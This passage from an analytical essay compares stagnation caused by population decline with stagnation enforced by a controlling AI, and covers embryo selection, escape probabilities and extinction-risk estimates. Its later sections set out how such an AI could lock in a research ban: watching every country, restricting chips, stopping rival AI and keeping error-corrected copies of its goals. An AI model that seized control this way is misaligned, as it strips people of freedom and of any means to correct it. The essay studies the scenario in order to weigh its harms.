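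Clones of brilliant scientists would also be less exceptional, on average, than the originals, whose ability came partly from upbringing and luck. Karavani and colleagues assume that genes account for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in IQ. On that assumption, clones of people with an IQ of 160 would average between 136 and 148, and between about 23 and 63 percent of them would score above 145. If IQ worldwide followed a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 190,000 of the 140 million children born each year would score that high. Ten thousand clones a year would add only 1 to 3 percent to that number.

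### Whether a country would try it

Lifland expects some countries to turn to cloning or genetic enhancement if stagnation looms, because he thinks the main obstacle is taboo. In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, he adds that any country that tried them might become a world power. An AI enforcing stagnation could stop such a country, but no outside authority would do so if the stagnation came only from falling fertility and harder-to-find ideas.

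A rich government could probably afford to try embryo selection. About 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year. Two rounds of IVF for each, at $20,000 a round, would cost about $144 billion, or half a percent of national income. Hungary's government says it spends ten times that share on families. The burden on women would be a bigger obstacle. IVF involves weeks of hormone injections and a minor operation, and it often fails. If couples felt they had to go through it, some might have fewer children, and a small fall in births could cancel the gain in talent.

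The incentive is weaker than Lifland suggests if the aim is to restart world progress. If a country with 5 percent of the world's researchers increased its number 2.8-fold, the world total would rise by only 9 percent, offsetting less than eight years of decline. Other countries could copy its discoveries more easily than the benefits of having more capable doctors, engineers and officials.

Any benefit would also be slow. A child takes 25 to 30 years to become a researcher, by which time a population that halves every 60 years would be 25 to 30 percent smaller. The full benefit to research would take another 40 years, as older scientists retired. Stagnation would also build up gradually, so a government might never feel it had to act.

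Selection would also work less well in much of the world. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains that scores predict best in populations like those used to build them, and most participants so far have had European ancestry. If a score's R² were a quarter as high in another population, the gain there would be half as large. Larger studies in Africa and Asia could reduce this problem, but countries there would have to collect the data before their researchers became scarce.

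Selecting for IQ can change other traits. Variants associated with higher IQ tend to raise the risk of autism and anorexia, and farm animals bred for a single trait have developed serious health problems. Parents could also select against these risks, but the gain in IQ would be smaller. Selecting for two unrelated traits with equal weight lowers the gain in each by about 30 percent.

Many people also object on moral grounds. In the early 20th century, supporters of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population through breeding, persuaded governments to sterilize people they considered unfit. Biopolitical Times' *Polygenic Traits, Human Embryos, and Eugenic Dreams* links today's embryo selection to that history. Voluntary selection is different from forced sterilization, but a programme meant to include every couple would pressure those who refused. If only rich families could afford it,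 their children would gain another advantage. But some philosophers, such as Julian Savulescu, argue that parents have a duty to select the child likely to have the best life.

Public opinion may be shifting in favor of embryo selection. In 2004, 28 percent of Americans approved of selecting embryos for strength or intelligence. In a survey that Meyer and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, 38 percent said that if they were already having IVF, they would probably use free, safe screening to improve a child's chance of attending a top college. Far fewer would probably choose IVF just to select embryos.

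### Quality against quantity

Charles Jones doubts that better researchers could make up for a disappearing population. In an interview in *Baby Bust* (Gilson 2022), he said it was hard to imagine one highly educated person replacing a billion people who included an Einstein or an Edison.

He was talking about education, which every child has to start from the beginning. Children inherit their parents' genetic gains, however, so each generation could add to the last. Suppose the population halved every 60 years, everyone used selection, and average IQ rose by 5 points with each 30-year generation. The number of people above 145 would still grow for about 240 years, reaching about 17 times its present level. It would then shrink, because people above 145 would already be so common that further gains couldn't make up for the falling population.

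Even selection this intensive couldn't keep technology growing by 1 percent a year if β is 3 and λ is 1. Research effort per person would have to rise about 3.5-fold every generation, but the share of people scoring above 145 would rise only 2.8-fold in the first generation and less in each later one. If everyone eventually scored above 145, that share would be about 740 times what it is now, which would offset only about 570 years of population decline. After that, researchers themselves would have to keep getting better, and there is presumably a limit to how far existing genetic variants can raise ability.

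Nobody knows whether the gains would add up over eight generations. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* describes a puzzling result that Young and colleagues found in British data. Variants associated with higher cognitive ability in their carriers tended to be associated with lower ability in the carriers' children who did not inherit them. If this reflects a real effect of parents on their children, part of the gain from selection could disappear in the next generation. Errors in the data are a more likely explanation, but they would also make polygenic scores less reliable.

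Embryo selection is therefore more likely to delay stagnation than prevent it. At realistic levels of use, it would offset perhaps 10 to 15 years of population decline. Iterated selection could do far more if it worked, but each child would still need decades to grow up and train. The population would also keep shrinking unless people had more children.

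## How much worse AI-enforced stagnation would be

AI-enforced stagnation might feel much like undirected stagnation to the people living through it, because in both cases technology would barely change within a lifetime. The two differ more in how easily they could end and in how likely humanity is to survive until they do.

### Ways out

| Escape route | Why it stays open if nobody enforces stagnation | Would a controlling AI have to close it? |
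|---|---|---|
| A society restarts growth | No authority can stop a country from paying for research | Yes, everywhere, though it could ignore small efforts |
| Fertility recovers | Groups with large families keep growing, and customs change | No, if it can keep the larger population from doing research |
| Genetic enhancement | Embryo selection already exists, and any government could subsidize it | Only if it made people much harder to control |
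| Building AI | Papers, chips and software survive, and any rich country could continue the work | Yes, before any other |

Most past stagnations ended with outside help, which would not exist if the whole world stagnated. A society might therefore take centuries to restart growth, even if nobody were preventing it. An AI enforcing stagnation would have to watch every country, but it could miss some inventors. If one in a thousand of today's researchers carried on in secret, technology would grow by only 0.001 percent a year in Jones's equation (with λ = 1). At that rate it would take about 70,000 years to double, even if ideas got no harder to find.

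Fertility could recover without anyone planning it, which makes a recovery the most dependable long-run escape from undirected stagnation. But it would not help people under a controlling AI. The AI could ban research and still let families be as large as they liked, because the ban would keep the number of people looking for ideas near zero even if the population grew to 50 billion.

Genetic enhancement would do little to end either kind of stagnation, since realistic use of embryo selection would offset only 10 to 15 years of population decline. An AI-enforced ban on research would also stop people from improving the method. They could still select embryos with the existing method, but an AI far ahead of any human would have little reason to worry that, after many generations, their descendants might become able enough to evade it.

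Building AI is the fastest way out of undirected stagnation, because machines that can do research might produce a century of progress in a decade, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes. An AI that enforced stagnation would try hardest to stop people from building a rival, because even a small group that succeeded could gain both a large research workforce and an ally strong enough to resist. People would know that such systems are possible and might still have instructions for building one, so the AI in control would probably have to restrict the supply of advanced chips as well as research.

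### Escape as a yearly chance

In a simple model, stagnation has a fixed chance, h, of ending each year. It then lasts 1/h years on average, and the chance that it is still going after t years is (1 − h)^t.

| Yearly chance of escape (h) | Average length | Still stagnant after 1,000 years | Still stagnant after 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 years | 0.7% | Practically 0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% | Practically 0% |
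| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% | Practically 0% |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 99.9% | 37% |
| 0.000001% | 100 million years | More than 99.9% | 99% |

If the escape routes are independent, their yearly chances roughly add up. Suppose the yearly chance is 0.05 percent that a society restarts growth, 0.03 percent that fertility recovers enough, and 0.01 percent for each of the other two routes. Stagnation would then last 1,000 years on average. Closing only the most likely route would double that to 2,000 years, and closing all but one of the least likely routes would raise it to 10,000. To make stagnation permanent, an AI has to close every route that could work.

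A constant h is a simplification. In MacAskill's example, where stagnation lasts either 200 years or ten thousand, a world still stagnant after 300 years would almost certainly stay stagnant for thousands more. Under a controlling AI, h might fall as the AI gained experience, or rise as people discovered its weaknesses.

### Why AI could bring the chance close to zero

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They argue AGI could remove the usual reasons institutions change. Rulers die and their successors want different things, but an AI doesn't age and can make exact copies of itself. Later judges reinterpret old laws, but an institution could store the AI systems that understood its original purpose and run them again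 whenever a new case came up. AI systems could also replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise rebel, and copies kept in many places could survive a natural disaster.

An AI could make accidental changes to its goals extremely rare by keeping several copies of them, comparing the copies, and restoring any damaged copy from a good one. If ten copies each had a 1 percent chance of corruption in a given year, and the failures were independent, all ten would fail in the same year about once in 10^20 years.

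The argument is about what would be possible, not what is likely. It also assumes that the institution has no serious military rival and that its AI systems reliably pursue the goals they start with. Holden Karnofsky had earlier relied on lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called lock-in one of the weakest points of his case and described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". That treatment drew partly on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a much fuller account, but nobody can test a claim about millions of years.

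### Why people might still get out

Copies protect against independent failures but not against a flaw they all share. If a flaw in the original goal had a one-in-a-million chance each year of making the AI drop the ban, h would be at least one in a million, however many copies there were. The words "human progress" could easily cause such a flaw. An AI would have to decide whether a new poem, a better way of teaching or a cheaper recipe for bread counted as progress, and its answers might become more permissive over time. It could avoid this by never changing itself, but then it might be less able to deal with a threat its designers had not foreseen.

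If ten AIs shared control, and each had a 0.01 percent chance a year of letting the people under it resume research, the ban would last about 1,000 years on average before one of them broke it. Joel Mokyr argues that rivalry between European states protected inventors in this way. But European kings needed inventors, whereas an AI that does its own research would gain little from human scientists, so rival AIs would have less reason than those kings to allow research. A war between the AIs could still end the ban.

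The restriction might also be temporary. An AI could forbid research on dangerous weapons, or all research, until people had better ways to prevent the use of such weapons. How long the ban lasted would depend on who decided when to lift it. A ban that came up for review every 50 years, with a 90 percent chance of renewal each time, would last 500 years on average. If the chance of renewal were 99.9 percent, the average would be 50,000 years.

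Nobody knows which of these cases would apply, and the average length of stagnation depends mostly on the worst one. If h is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million, stagnation lasts about 500,000 years on average, although it has nearly a 50 percent chance of ending within a few centuries.

### Which kind is more dangerous

Undirected stagnation could be the more dangerous of the two while it lasts. If the yearly risk of destruction is 0.1 percent, the chance of destruction over 1,000 years is

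1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

Progress could be a way out of this danger. Suppose that, without stagnation, people would need 100 years to develop good defences against nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. At the same yearly risk, the chance of destruction in that time would be about 10 percent. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues more generally that faster progress in all fields reduces the total risk, because the world spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and becomes rich sooner, and richer people are willing to give up more for safety. In the paper's model, risk can rise and then fall as technology advances.

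*Existential Risk and Growth* allows for exceptions where governments make bad enough safety policy or where speed itself adds enough risk. Speed could add risk because people don't think any faster when technology advances faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if the last century's events had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that having to decide within a day would have led to a far riskier choice. Stagnation also avoids the dangers of the technologies people would have invented next.

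The 0.1 percent is an assumption, and probably a high one. Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, cites a large 2023 forecasting exercise in which specialists put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, or about 0.08 percent a year. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 1 percent, or about 0.013 percent a year. These estimates include extinction caused by advanced AI, which a world in undirected stagnation would not face, but they leave out disasters that permanently ruin civilization without killing everyone.

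| Yearly risk | Chance of destruction in 200 years | In 1,000 years | In 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013% (superforecasters) | 3% | 12% | 73% |
| 0.08% (specialists) | 15% | 55% | More than 99% |
| 0.1% (assumed above) | 18% | 63% | More than 99% |

A shrinking population would have fewer resources for dealing with some disasters. Geruso and Spears give the example of an asteroid, which costs the same to deflect however many people it threatens. If everyone is equally rich, a tax of 0.1 percent on 10 billion people raises twice as much as a tax of 50 percent on 10 million. At 1.5 children per woman, world population would take about 600 years to fall from 9 billion to 10 million. Geruso and Spears also doubt that a small population could develop something like the mRNA vaccines in time for a pandemic.

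*Depopulation and longtermism*, a summary of a later version of their chapter, adds the danger of a disaster that causes a large and lasting loss without killing everyone. *Is existential risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* points out that the population's recovery would depend on how many children the survivors chose to have.

Fewer people might also do less harm to the environment, though Kuruc (2026) argues in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* that this benefit is much smaller than people think. For climate change, one reason is that countries need to cut emissions within decades, and a fall in births barely changes the population that soon.

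An AI that could enforce a worldwide ban on research could also stop a nuclear war or seize an engineered virus. It would have reason to prevent a war that might destroy its computers, but less reason to protect people from a disease that could not hurt it. People would also depend on a single system, so one fault in it, or one change in its goals, could kill everyone. Such an AI might keep humanity safe for ten thousand years, but its power to forbid research does not guarantee that it would.

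### Whether a smaller population only slows history

Kuruc questions whether a slowdown caused by falling population harms anyone, as one reader of Hanson's post also did. Economists usually plot technology against time, and on such a graph a smaller population is clearly worse off in any given year. But fewer people also live through each of those years. With λ = 1, Jones's equation implies that technology depends only on how many years of human life people have lived so far, added together:

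A = (A₀^β + βθ × i)^(1/β)

Here i is the number of person-years lived since the starting date, and θ (theta) is a constant that includes the share of people doing research. The date doesn't appear in the formula, so a person born after a given number of person-years finds the same technology whether humanity took one century or five to reach that number.

In Kuruc's example, 20 billion people will live for 100 years each, and an important invention takes a trillion person-years of effort. If 10 billion people live in the first century and 10 billion in the second, the invention arrives after 100 years, so the first group never has it and the second has it all their lives. If all 20 billion live at once, it arrives after 50 years, and everyone has it for half of their life. Either way, people live a trillion person-years without the invention and a trillion with it.

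The exact tie depends on the assumptions. If researchers duplicate one another's work (λ below 1), a smaller population finds more ideas per person, so each person is better off. If people gradually forget what they know, a larger population is better, because more people can use an idea before it is lost. In Kuruc's calculation with λ at 0.75, the smaller population does better if people lose 0.1 percent of their knowledge a year, and the larger one does better if they lose 0.3 percent. Nobody has measured the rate of loss well enough to choose between these figures.

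Permanent depopulation would still be harmful. In *Population Flows and the Speed of History*, a set of slides on the same argument, Kuruc (2023) describes Jones's Empty Planet as the usual path of history cut short by "voluntary extinction". The people who do live are as well off as their counterparts in a growing world, and the loss is everyone who would have come after them. If the population eventually recovers, those people could still live, only later.

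Delay then matters only if something ends human history at a fixed date. Suppose an asteroid will hit in year 500. A population of 100 lives 50,000 person-years before then, and a population of 500 lives 250,000, including the later person-years, when people are best off. But if people destroy themselves with a future invention, both populations reach that invention after the same number of person-years, and the smaller one survives for more calendar years. In the forecasts that Kuruc cites, natural causes account for less than 1 percent of the extinction risk this century.

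The same reasoning lowers the 63 percent. If the danger comes from rare people who want to kill everyone, it should depend on how many people there are. If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, all future person-years add up to only what today's population would live in a century. A yearly risk of 0.1 percent at today's population then adds up to about 10 percent, however long the decline lasts. But the risk of nuclear war depends more on governments and arsenals than on the number of people, and several governments could keep their weapons while their populations halved. If 0.1 percent is the right starting point, the true figure for a stagnation of 1,000 years is probably between 10 and 63 percent.

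Kuruc's reassurance about falling population does not extend to AI-enforced stagnation, because the person-years lived under a ban would produce no ideas. A permanent ban would deprive later people of progress that a falling population would only delay. With β = 3, λ = 1 and technology initially growing by 1 percent a year, a free population of constant size would have 3.1 times today's technology after 1,000 years and 6.7 times after 10,000. Under the ban, it would still have today's technology unless the AI shared its own.

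### How much of the loss to charge to AI

A fair estimate of the harm must compare AI-enforced stagnation with what would otherwise happen, which might include undirected stagnation. MacAskill gave undirected stagnation a 35 percent chance this century, and Lifland gave it 5 percent. If it lasted 1,000 years with a 63 percent chance of ending in destruction, it would put at risk

0.35 × 0.63 ≈ 22% or 0.05 × 0.63 ≈ 3%

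of the future that people could expect without a controlling AI.

The table shows the loss from AI-enforced stagnation under different assumptions about what it replaces. A value of 100 represents a future in which humanity survives and keeps progressing. The calculations use a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and count no other dangers.

| Undirected stagnation in the comparison | Share of the future at risk | Loss if AI-enforced stagnation is worth 0 | Loss if it is worth 10 |
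|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 | 90 |
| 5% chance, lasting 1,000 years | 3% | 97 | 87 |
| 35% chance, lasting 1,000 years | 22% | 78 | 68 |
| 35% chance, with the lengths in MacAskill's example | 9% | 91 | 81 |
| 35% chance, with risk proportional to a shrinking population | 3% | 97 | 87 |
| 52% chance, lasting 1,000 years | 33% | 67 | 57 |

The fourth row gives a smaller share at risk than the third, although stagnation lasts longer on average in MacAskill's example. In nine cases out of ten it lasts 200 years, with an 18 percent chance of destruction. The very long cases raise the average length a lot, but the chance of destruction in each can't exceed 100 percent.

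The last row uses the 25 percent chance of stagnation that Lifland inferred for worlds without transformative AI, which would put about 16 percent of the future at risk. This is the right comparison if the alternative to a controlling AI is never building advanced AI. The 35 and 5 percent figures also cover futures in which AI prevents stagnation, so they suit a comparison with all the alternatives to a controlling AI.

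Undirected stagnation can reduce the loss by at most the probability that it happens. Even if it always ended in destruction, a 52 percent chance of it would leave an expected value of 48. On the table's figures, the loss would disappear only if life under the ban were worth between 67 and 97, which is most of what a free humanity could achieve. Other dangers would further lower the expected value that the ban is compared with.

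The calculation also assumes that the danger mostly passes once progress resumes. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticizes estimates that ignore background risk, meaning the dangers that remain after the one in question has been dealt with. If the risk stayed at 0.1 percent a year forever, humanity would last 1,000 years on average, with or without stagnation. An AI that cut the risk to 0.01 percent a year would let humanity last ten times as long, which could outweigh the loss of progress. The case against AI-enforced stagnation is therefore much stronger if free people would eventually use their progress to make themselves safe.

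### How the verdict depends on values

For someone who cares most about humanity's long-run potential, the key question is whether progress resumes before a disaster destroys humanity. If h is the yearly chance that progress resumes and x is the yearly risk of destruction, the chance that progress resumes first is about h / (h + x).

| Case | Yearly chance of escape | Yearly risk of destruction | Chance that progress resumes first |
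|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected stagnation | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Undirected, with the superforecasters' risk | 0.1% | 0.013% | 88% |
| Controlling AI, risk 10 times lower | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Controlling AI, risk 10,000 times lower | 0.0001% | 0.00001% | 91% |
| Controlling AI with a temporary ban | 1% | 0.01% | 99% |

By this measure, AI-enforced stagnation is worse unless the AI reduces the risk of destruction at least as much as it reduces the chance of escape. The risk level in the fourth row would be very hard to achieve, because natural disasters alone carry about five times that risk in the forecasts Kuruc cites. If an AI did achieve it, people would wait nearly a million years on average. MacAskill suggests in his notes to What We Owe The Future that the Earth could remain habitable for perhaps 500 million years, and a million years is only 0.2 percent of that. If h is exactly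 zero, reducing the risk of destruction does not help.

The verdict can change if potential means the number of good lives. Geruso and Spears calculate that if the world settled permanently at the recent US rate of 1.66 children per woman, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. A controlling AI that kept a population of 10 billion alive and well for as long as the Earth was habitable would allow more than a million times as many future lives as that. This would still be far fewer than if humanity spread to other stars, since the Milky Way alone has at least 100 billion stars.

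People who care mainly about those alive at the time might consider the ban on research fairly minor compared with how the AI otherwise treated them. With β = 3, λ = 1 and a population shrinking by 1 percent a year, undirected progress would raise income by about 30 percent in the first 50 years and eventually by 59 percent in total. A ban would prevent that gain. An AI could more than make up for it by sharing its own medicines and machines, or could leave people much poorer by taking land and energy for itself.

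Undirected stagnation also harms people alive at the time, even if Kuruc is right about history as a whole. A young person today would see fewer inventions in their lifetime if the population were shrinking than if it were growing. Later people would gain what this person lost, but a patient who died before a cure was found would not benefit.

The clearest reason to prefer undirected stagnation is that it leaves people free. A couple who have one child and a scientist who gives up on a hard problem are making their own choices, and others can choose differently. If an AI enforced stagnation, people couldn't try to cure a disease without its permission, even if it kept them rich and safe. They would lose that freedom on the first day, so this objection doesn't depend on any estimate of the distant future.

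Governments in a free world could still treat people badly while trying to avoid stagnation. When Geruso and Spears described their work to a colleague in public health, she warned that politicians would use falling population to justify a new round of repression. A government that forced women to have children would violate their freedom far more directly than a ban on research, though people could resist or replace that government more easily than they could a controlling AI.

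People might also choose an AI-enforced ban, perhaps after a disaster caused by a new technology. If they could repeal it later, they would have given up little freedom, and h would be well above zero. If the AI did not allow repeal, the generation that chose the ban would have decided for all later generations, including people born thousands of years after the disaster was forgotten.
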